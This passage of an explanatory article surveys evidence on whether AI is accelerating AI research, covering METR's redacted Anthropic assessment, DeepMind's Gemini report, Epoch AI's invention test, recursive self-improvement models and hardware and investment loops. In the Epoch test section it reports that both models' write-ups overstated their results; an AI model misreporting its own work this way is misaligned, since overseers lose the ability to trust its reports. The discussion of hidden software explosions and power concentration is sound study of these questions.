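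People still lead the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds it up mostly by assisting them, and METR saw some signs that AI working alone will soon contribute more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

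The doubled pace could be an overestimate. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The index also favours tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI likewise found a clear acceleration on several measures in its own study, but warned that it may not extend to work that is hard to verify. METR also gives reasons why the doubled pace could be an underestimate. Some of the growth rates it saw had risen again very recently, and the index has at times understated how much a new model can do in practice.

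METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or chips for training or experiments would stop progress within 12 months. This matters for the debate about experiments, because a severe shortage of computing power for them should show up first at a company whose supply of AI labour is growing rapidly. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its answer.

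### What Anthropic removed

The full assessment was about 100 pages long. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also declined a few requests for data. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

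Outsiders can therefore examine the 1.9 figure but not most of what convinced METR that AI was behind it. Even the missing pages might not settle whether it was, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic have doubts about how to interpret the data, according to Infobae.

The two organisations' incentives are less of a problem than the redactions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome news that a company's products are improving twice as fast. But its earlier public statements had erred toward understatement. METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration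 at the time.

### No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its own assessment in October, in the safety and security report for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, lists the study of research automation inside the company among the report's new additions. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, DeepMind asked 12 senior managers and specialists about their work and tracked its models on an index of 92 tests. It found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole and rated the risk from such acceleration as low for now.

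"Significant" here means statistically significant. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, which is about 30 per cent faster. With so few months of data, a difference of that size could easily be chance, but it could also be real. A 30 per cent speed-up is at the low end of what METR thinks possible for Anthropic, so the two companies' figures are compatible, although they come from different tests and periods. DeepMind's result is good evidence against a tripling of its pace but weak evidence against a modest speed-up.

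Argon itself scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more investment and computing power, not to AI doing research. A company whose AI had started to speed up its research would also produce a model above the trend, so one model's score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic because it saw the records. No outside group has published a similar check on DeepMind.

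According to the assessment, people remain essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run has gone wrong. Argon solves only about half the tasks on an internal DeepMind test.

Google's leaders have been more enthusiastic in public. In the week of the report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create the next Gemini. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, published by The News International at the end of November, reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. These remarks don't necessarily contradict the October assessment, because its figures on code stop in September and AI may have begun to matter more in the following two months.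 But Brin was speaking at an event about a new product, and neither executive gave a measurement comparable to the index, so the October figures deserve more weight until DeepMind publishes newer ones.

### Why the amount of AI-written code says little

AI writes more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, yet the company found no significant speed-up in its research. The share of code that AI writes, though often cited in discussions of self-improvement, is a poor measure of how fast research is going.

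The percentage of code written by AI doesn't show how much more code a team produces, or whether anyone needed the additional lines. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 75 of those lines, the team produces as much code as before and has more free time. If people still write 100 lines and AI adds another 300, AI's share is also 75 per cent, but the team produces four times as much code.

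The share also counts code that a person planned, corrected and approved. DeepMind tracks a stricter measure, the proportion of code changes that people hand over to an agent completely. It rose quickly, from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed a person's input. Even a company that automates nearly all of its programming can be held up waiting for experiments to finish.

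The total amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic reported in its essay on AI building itself that code output had risen eightfold. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate what this implies for a single researcher's output. If people spent half their time on code before AI, and code and other work partly substitute for each other as in a Cobb–Douglas function (a common assumption in economics), then an eightfold increase in code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

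Kwa also considers a stricter case, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Instant coding would free up half of everyone's time, so people could do at most twice as much research and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code fits this case only if much of the new code is surplus. Kwa concludes that if each line is worth as much as a line was before 2025, coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

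That condition may well not hold. AI often writes longer code than a person would, and people ask for things that were not worth programming when code took more work to write. One commenter on Kwa's note described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not double a company's progress, which also depends on chips.

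### Why staff estimates are unreliable

Companies can also ask researchers how much AI helps them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and a gain for one person doesn't carry over in full to a whole company. If both figures are roughly right, employees became about 12 times as productive while the company's pace only doubled.

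Estimates of how much AI helps depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI made them about three times as fast, but that it made what they produced only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value if, for example, a person finishes a minor task in a tenth of the time and then spends the afternoon on other minor tasks. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

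METR's first controlled trial, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of those programmers and 47 new ones, whom it paid 50 dollars an hour. They had to list their tasks in advance so that METR could compare work done with AI and without it. METR (2026) reported that this design had stopped working by February 2026, because AI had become so useful that some programmers no longer wanted to take part and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The people and tasks that remained were the ones AI helped least, so the trial would understate the speed-up by an unknown amount.

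Estimates from people who follow the companies closely tend to be lower than those from the staff polls. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from the spring of 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at around 1.4 times at the start of the year, and at 1.6 times a few months later at OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures describe how much faster engineers get through their work, so the effect on overall progress would have been smaller. They are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that the large gains METR found are mostly recent.

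### A test of invention

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models can do research on their own. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which had the advantage of already knowing about the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

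This is more direct evidence about invention than any count of code, because an AI would have to find better training methods to improve its successors. The models did this badly. Their overstated write-ups would be a further problem in a loop with no people to check them.

However, the test covers only one method, which was chosen because it had worked. Human researchers might often fail too if they were given the same problem from scratch. Large companies can also spend far more on experiments than Epoch did. The result is consistent with METR's. At Anthropic, researchers pick the ideas and AI helps carry them out, which can double the pace even if AI produces few good ideas.

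### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI already speeds up the people at Anthropic who build the next AI, which is a weak kind of recursion. Strong recursion would require progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by lead author Tom Cunningham of METR and his colleagues, calls this self-sustaining acceleration and tries to estimate how close AI is to it.

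They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithmic progress a given increase in research effort buys;
- how much a better AI adds to research effort;
- how much better algorithms raise the capability of AI.

As with Forethought's r, progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and use published data for the first and third quantities. They find that the product passes 1 if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, research productivity doubles about every eight points, compared with every five at 15 per cent.

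By this estimate, the loop has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs, and the authors see ample evidence that the figure has been rising. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But the 9 per cent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which often overstate the benefit. Other inputs are uncertain too. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 3 to 10 times a year, partly because they cover different parts of the training process. Companies publish their total headcount but not how many employees do research.

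The technologist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical and argues that the loop is five to ten times too weak for an explosion. METR's later finding makes this harder to believe. To see why, suppose that the loop has a fraction s of the strength an explosion requires, and that the supply of people and chips keeps growing at a steady rate. Each unit of progress from those sources makes research productive enough to yield another s units, which yield another s² units, and so on. In the standard growth model, the pace of progress eventually settles at 1/(1−s) times what it would have been without AI's help.

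| Strength of the loop, as a share of what it needs | Eventual pace, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 40% | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 100% | Keeps rising |

If Naam is right, s is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI should speed up progress by no more than about a quarter. METR's central figures suggest a pace of 2 where it would have been 1.2 without AI, or about 1.7 times as fast. That implies an s of about 0.4, meaning the loop has about 40 per cent of the strength it needs. It would be too weak by a factor of two or three, compared with five to ten on Naam's estimate.

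This calculation doesn't refute Naam. The higher of his two figures still fits if Anthropic's true acceleration is only 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range. A weak loop could also produce a temporary doubling, because a useful new tool such as a coding agent speeds up research at once, and the boost then fades as the easier ideas run out. Naam's estimate will be much more plausible if Anthropic's pace falls back over the next year, and much less plausible if it doubles again without faster growth in chips or staff.

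A real acceleration could also stop for other reasons. AI helps most with the parts of training that are easy to check, such as making a model run faster on the same chips. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each taking half the computing power, and AI improves only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Some processes are also near their limits. Software that already uses chips at 50 per cent of their full capacity can at most double its efficiency. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts, speeding up and then stalling until AI learns to help with whatever is holding it back.

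An acceleration could also be lasting but narrow, because the loop can continue even if AI improves only at work that is easy to check. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, so we would expect to see it at the start of either a narrow or a broad acceleration.

### The cost of running AI researchers

How much AI speeds up research depends on how many copies of a model a company can run and how long each can work on a problem. Both require inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as members of the public do. If he is even roughly right, outsiders who try the same model will underestimate what it can do inside the company.

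Research teams at DeepMind now compete for access to models. The head of its work on recursive self-improvement wrote that the self-reinforcing cycle enters a new stage when a team asks for an allowance of time on Argon instead of raw chips. A team that makes this choice expects more from additional AI labour than from additional experiments, at least for now.

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute companies use for research. The amount matters for any forecast. If Anthropic doubled its pace by devoting a small share of its chips to AI researchers, it could speed up much more by raising that share. If it already devotes a large share, further gains must come from better models, more efficient software or new chips. METR saw the spending figures, but outsiders can't use them to tell which is true.

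### Forecasts for 2027

Many people in the field now expect AI to take over AI research soon. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would be leading research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI, for a report published in October, that they expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months unless governments slowed it down.

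The most detailed recent forecast is the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

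Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That is a good reason to expect faster progress, but replacing the best researchers is much harder than helping them. Within about a year, AI would have to learn to choose research directions and diagnose failed training runs, which DeepMind still leaves to people. It would also have to score far above 15 per cent on tests like Epoch's. The forecast implicitly assumes that these abilities will improve about as quickly as the well-specified skills that METR measured, and there is little evidence for or against this.

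But recent predictions have tended to be too cautious. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

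## Could the loop run through chips and factories?

An intelligence explosion could still happen even if the software loop died out. Most of the models discussed so far hold the stock of chips fixed, but AI could also design better chips and help build more of them. This idea is older than the software version, since Solomonoff's speed explosion already involved AI systems designing faster computers.

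Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes how three feedback loops could fit together. Besides the software loop, there is a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots make more chips. In both chip loops, the extra computing power goes into training and running better AI, which then improves chip designs or increases production further.

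### What each loop automates

In the software loop, AI takes over the work of all the researchers and engineers at an AI company. One turn of the loop takes about three months, the time needed to train a new leading model, though fine-tuning is much quicker. Forethought estimates that software could become roughly a trillion times as efficient before it reached physical limits. The first AI to match top human experts might need 10^29 operations of training, while a person learns with about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold gain. The remaining factor of ten million is a guess about how far software could surpass the brain, and the uncertainty is very wide.

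The chip technology loop needs AI to do all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Each turn of the loop takes many months, because factories have to adopt the new technology and then print a stock of chips. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay, but it has to wait for a better ASML machine to be built and installed. Forethought thinks chips of the current type could improve about a hundredfold, and a millionfold if they approached Landauer's limit, the least energy ordinary computing can use to erase one bit of information. Computers that avoid erasing information might go further.

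Chip production is the hardest loop to automate. AI and robots would have to do all the mining, transport, construction and factory work, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Output could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold if space-based solar panels captured everything the sun emits.

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in this order. AI companies can record their own workflows and train models on them, but much of the knowledge behind chips belongs to specialists at other companies, who pass it on through apprenticeship. Robotics has also progressed more slowly than most of AI.

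### How strong are the hardware loops?

A loop accelerates if r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of total research, is above 1. For chip technology, historical data suggest that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, adjusts this figure. If human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs, r for thinking alone is about 3. Better chips let a company train more capable models as well as run more copies, which might double r to 6. Allowing for the easiest ideas running out lowers r to perhaps 4. Many experts think current chips are close to fundamental limits, which would lower it further, though probably not below 1.

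The step from 3 to 6 is the least certain, since it depends on how much more research a smarter model gets done. Without it, the same deductions would leave r at 2 or less, with a much smaller margin above 1. Forethought gives this loop only about a 65 per cent chance of accelerating by itself, which is modest for an r it describes as comfortably above 1.

These estimates also come from decades in which chip research grew gradually, whereas AI could quickly multiply the research workforce many times over. Standard growth models assume that any number of researchers can divide up the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, though it still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion. Chip research looks especially exposed to this problem, because a million AI engineers could compare designs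 overnight but then have to wait for the same few factories to make test chips.

For chip production, Forethought relies more on argument than on data. If robots can do everything involved in making robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many, so r is 1. If they also improve the design of robots, r is above 1. Scarce raw materials lower r, but innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. Human population growth is a partial precedent, since the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

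Forethought estimates about an 80 per cent chance that the production loop would accelerate by itself. This depends heavily on robots doing every job. If people still have to do a few essential jobs, doubling the number of robots less than doubles output, and r starts below the threshold.

### Two weak loops can make a strong one

Better software and better chips multiply each other's effect on the number of AI researchers a company can run, so the r values of the loops add up. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1.

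Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip technology, and AI researchers divide their time between the two in fixed proportions. Each time the total amount of research doubles, software becomes 1.62 times as efficient and chips become 1.52 times as powerful. If only software improves, the workforce grows 1.62-fold, but the next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes 23 per cent longer. If both improve, the workforce grows 2.46-fold and the next doubling takes 19 per cent less time.

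| Loops running | Total r | First doubling of research | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| Chip technology | 0.6 | 12 months | 15.8 | 20.9 | 27.6 | 36.4 |
| Both | 1.3 | 12 months | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

The example makes the combined loop look faster than it would be, because it assumes better chips are available immediately. A company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already owns, but to benefit from a better chip design it has to make and install new chips. By the fifth doubling, the combined loop would need a new stock of chips in about five months. If making and installing them took longer, the acceleration would stall until AI found a way to shorten the delay. Generation time limits the software loop in the same way, but a generation of chips takes much longer.

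### Three kinds of explosion

The loops probably start in order and keep running once they have started, so Forethought considers three combinations most likely.

| Explosion | What AI has automated | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | AI research | About 50% | 10^12 |
| Software and chip technology | Also all research on computing hardware | About 75% | 10^18 |
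| Full stack | Also all the labour of making chips | About 90% | 10^23, or 10^32 with all the sun's energy |

These percentages apply only if AI has already taken over all the work in the second column, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war, so they are not the overall chance of an explosion. The loops also tend to be strong or weak together. If extra computing power doesn't make AI more intelligent, for example, both hardware loops are weaker. Forethought therefore thinks that very fast acceleration and no acceleration are both more plausible than separate estimates for each loop would suggest.

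Forethought compares the possible gains with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software might provide about four more such steps, chip technology two, and chip production between two and five. The comparison assumes that capability will keep rising with effective compute as it has in recent years, over a range vastly wider than anyone has observed. The figures for chips and energy have some basis in physics, but the number of steps is speculative.

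Forethought thinks an explosion might in theory eventually double effective compute in about a day, roughly a hundred times the recent pace. Part of the case is that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days. But a fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and a factory that made general-purpose chips might take longer to copy itself.

Forethought describes three scenarios. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough, and a full-stack explosion starts at roughly the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 before it speeds up. In the bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion runs out after about a thousandfold gain, and the hardware loops take over slowly. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking so much that progress never noticeably pauses.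 Forethought says strategists have given little attention to the first two, even though in both of them significantly superhuman AI arrives only after a long industrial build-up.

### What AI has improved so far

Chips and the tools for designing them already improve each other. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips power better design software, and suggests that AI's share of the work may change. So far, the measured gains from AI have been real but small.

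*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions an early case, a 2022 DeepMind system that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, the main operation in training AI. Some of its methods ran 10 to 20 per cent faster than the usual ones on the same chips. In May 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test picks the best. AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip, by 23 per cent. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent, so the kernel must originally have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. Halving the training time would take about 70 improvements of that size.

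AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Engineers confirmed that the change was correct, though the usual design software would have caught the same redundancy later. An older Google system, AlphaChip, arranges the components on a chip in hours, and Google has used its layouts in several generations of AI chips. Outside researchers have disputed how much better these layouts are than those by engineers or commercial software.

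Today's models are far more capable than the ones behind these results, so the gains are best treated as a lower bound. Faster kernels are also the quickest hardware-side improvement, since they need no new chips. But they can yield only modest gains. For bigger ones, AI would have to change the chips themselves and wait for factories to make them.

### Paying for more chips

AI can also add to the supply of chips by earning the money to buy them, even if it doesn't design or build any. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a loop in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. The loop can apply to a whole economy or to a single company. It could sustain an acceleration even without AI doing any research, if doubling a company's training chips and data improved its AI enough to more than double its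 revenue.

The threshold is lower if the software loop is running too, because the strengths of these loops also add up. If the software loop has 60 per cent of the strength it needs, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the financial loop could supply the other 40 per cent if doubling a company's training chips and data raised revenue by about a third. Nobody has measured the actual increase, though a third seems modest. The calculation also assumes that investment keeps pace with revenue and that chips don't become more expensive as companies buy more of them.

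Both assumptions look doubtful on the figures for 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion this year on data centres and other capital projects, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. This is about three times what they spent two years ago, a growth rate of over 70 per cent a year. Revenue is rising more slowly. Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing power to AI developers, recently grew by 37 per cent, its fastest rate in 18 quarters. When Meta raised its spending forecast earlier in the year, it partly blamed higher component prices, so some of the extra money is paying more for the same chips.

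For now, the loop depends largely on revenue that investors expect but companies have not yet earned. Of the four companies, only Microsoft still generates more cash than it spends. Oracle, which builds data centres for customers such as OpenAI, reports $664 billion of contracted future revenue and plans to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and issuing new shares. Oracle will collect the contracted revenue only if its customers can pay, which depends on demand for AI.

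The commitments extend far beyond this year. Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*, citing Bloomberg, puts the future commitments of the four companies and Oracle at $3.2 trillion, including $1.3 trillion for leases that have not yet begun. Alphabet alone has committed over $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier. Some of the total is unrelated to AI, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's payments for licensed content, and some of Meta's leases run for 30 years. Long contracts would keep chips arriving for a while even if investors lost confidence. They would also make a revenue shortfall harder to absorb, and a company facing one would probably cut back on new orders.

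The loop can draw on every industry that AI makes more productive across a whole economy. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this feedback with research in several industries, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

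This result is striking because it needs so little automation outside software. A cautious reading is that partial automation elsewhere in the economy could make up for a software loop that is slightly too weak. The six years are not a literal forecast, because infinite growth would need generation times that shrink towards zero.

### Factories, robots and slow experiments

Other industries offer some guidance on how much faster AI could build a chip factory. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that with unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Construction times for similar buildings vary widely between countries, so part of the delay must come from rules and organisation,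 which could change. But chips are much harder to make than cars or robots. They require clean rooms and nanometre precision, while the gears in a robot's joints need only micrometre precision.

Even governments at war have achieved only a limited speed-up in production. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War, and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière conclude that a sudden surge in demand can raise the yearly growth multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That increase alone would not bring doubling times close to days.

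A full-stack explosion also needs far more robots than exist. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. If robots became capable of most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Precision gears would be the main shortage, since the entire current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Finding workers would be easier, since factories making ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run.

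Billions of people do physical work, so a few million robots would not close the production loop by 2030. But these estimates assume that ordinary managers are in charge, and they leave out robots building robots, which would speed up production after the first waves. The loop could also begin with people. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss an industrial explosion that starts with human labour directed by AI, then moves to machines that can reproduce themselves, and then to manufacturing that places individual atoms. In the first phase, AI could make workers much more productive, but growth would still depend on the number of workers.

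Energy is a more immediate constraint than Forethought's distant limits imply. Sunlight could power vastly more computing, but companies still have to build the power stations and transmission lines. Cunningham and colleagues list power and capital among the things that could slow the growth of computing.

The delay from physical experiments may be the hardest to remove. An AI system can test many changes to a program in minutes, but testing a new way of printing chips requires printing some, and a smarter researcher waits just as long for the machine. Slow experiments also make chip research harder to automate, because models get less automatic feedback to learn from. Simulations would reduce the number of experiments needed if they were accurate for untried designs.

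### Who would control it, and who would notice

A software explosion could happen inside existing data centres. Its pace would depend on decisions within one company, and outsiders might see little of it, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest. A full-stack explosion would need mines, factories and power lines on an enormous scale, which would be hard to hide. Listed companies also have to disclose large commitments, which is how the public knows about Alphabet's trillion dollars.

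The type of explosion would also affect who held power. In a software explosion, according to Forethought, whoever started with the most chips and the best algorithms would have control. That probably means the United States, which hosts most of the computing power, and possibly a single company if it got far enough ahead. If progress also required better chips, the countries that supply the chip industry would also have power, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML, for example, could slow everyone down by withholding its chipmaking machines.

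A full-stack explosion would involve many more countries. Forethought expects those with a strong industrial base and permissive rules to do well, and names China and the Gulf states. The robot figures support this for China, which builds factories faster than most Western countries and has robot part suppliers, assemblers and customers close together. Its advantage in ordinary factories would matter less as long as the most advanced chips depended on foreign technology. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states might win the industrial race even if they lose the race to AGI.

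Power that starts out widely spread might not stay that way. If a country with a tenth of the world's industry doubled its industry every year, while everyone else's doubled every two years, it would have more than the rest of the world combined in a little over six years.

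## Could scaling or a new method be enough without self-improvement?

Superintelligence could arrive while people still do the research. Companies could keep adding computing power to methods much like today's, or somebody could invent a better method. Scaling is easier to forecast, though past trends predict how much computing power companies will have much better than they predict what AI will be able to do with it. Scaling would probably not turn a single system into a superintelligence without some new ideas. But results from 2026 show that systems close to today's designs can do much more than many experts expected.

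### Tenfold a year

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They get this figure by multiplying three trends:

- Hardware: for six decades, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year.
- Investment: over the past decade, spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year.
- Algorithms: the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year.

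The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every copy of an AI system running today, the world could then run more copies than there are people.

Small errors in a yearly rate make a huge difference over a decade. A more recent estimate is that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which by itself would make the ten-year total about a thousand times larger. The 2.5-fold yearly growth in investment looks too fast to last, because spending would be about 9,500 times as high after ten years. At that rate, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would be spending more than the world's annual output within about six years, and their budgets are already growing more slowly than that.

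Genewein and colleagues expect better hardware and algorithms to cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could afford projects that now need a large budget, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. That would change the economy a great deal even if AI never became more capable. Whether many cheap copies could together amount to a superintelligence is a separate question.

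### From computing power to ability

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict how a model's error falls as its developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The usual formula is a power law:

error = k · C^(−α)

C is computing power, k is a constant, and α (alpha) sets how quickly the error falls. Every tenfold increase in C cuts the error by the same percentage. If α is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and ten such increases leave about a third of the original error.

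These formulas have often predicted the error of much larger models very well, though simple versions have failed in some settings. Developers have to increase training data along with model size. A model called Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained on too little data for their size.

Lower error usually means a more capable model, but scaling laws don't predict which abilities a model will gain, or when. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole task only 11 per cent of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises smoothly to 95 per cent, it will complete the task 60 per cent of the time. Anyone who counts only completed tasks will think the model has suddenly gained a new ability. At least some of the apparent leaps in AI capability may come from measuring it this way.

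Genewein and colleagues don't know how quickly ability will grow with effective compute. If effective compute keeps growing at its current rate and each step in ability takes ten times as much of it as the last, AI will gain about one step a year. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, ability will grow exponentially.

One theoretical argument for scaling is that intelligence is a form of search. Learning is a search through possible explanations, and planning is a search through possible futures, so more computing power means more search and more intelligence. But naive search fails even in chess, because there are far too many possible games to examine. Strong chess programs rely on good guesses about which moves are worth examining. Built-in assumptions like these make a search manageable, but they can also limit how good a system can get, no matter how much computing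 power it has. Today's models also improve when they spend longer on a problem, but the gains level off fairly quickly. Genewein and colleagues conclude that scaling would be enough in theory, but that in practice individual systems will also need new ideas.

### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero shows how far a fixed design can go when it produces its own training data. Its neural network suggested promising moves in a given position and estimated who was winning. A search program used these suggestions to look ahead, so it found better moves than the network would alone. DeepMind then trained the network to match the results of the search. The improved network guided the next search, which produced still better moves to train on. AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of training, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

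Each AlphaZero network helped to train a better one, so Genewein and colleagues count this as memetic RSI, or self-improvement through data. In that sense, scaling already involves some self-improvement, since companies now use part of their computing power to generate data. But AlphaZero did no research and could not change how it learned, so its design and computing power limited how good it could become. An AI that invented better learning methods could raise that limit.

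AlphaZero could also use the rules of the game to determine who had won. Language models can be trained in a similar loop in mathematics. A model writes many solutions, software discards the wrong ones, and the next model trains on the rest. There is some evidence that models stop improving, or even get worse, when they train repeatedly on their own output without such a filter.

### What today's systems lack

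Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, then refine it with selected examples and practice tasks. The model's parameters usually stay fixed after that. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this recipe isn't enough even for AGI. The main gaps are:

- Continual learning. People get better at a job by doing it. A model with fixed parameters has to rely on notes or on the text in front of it, and retraining it on new material can make it forget old skills.
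- Data efficiency. Transformer notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars.
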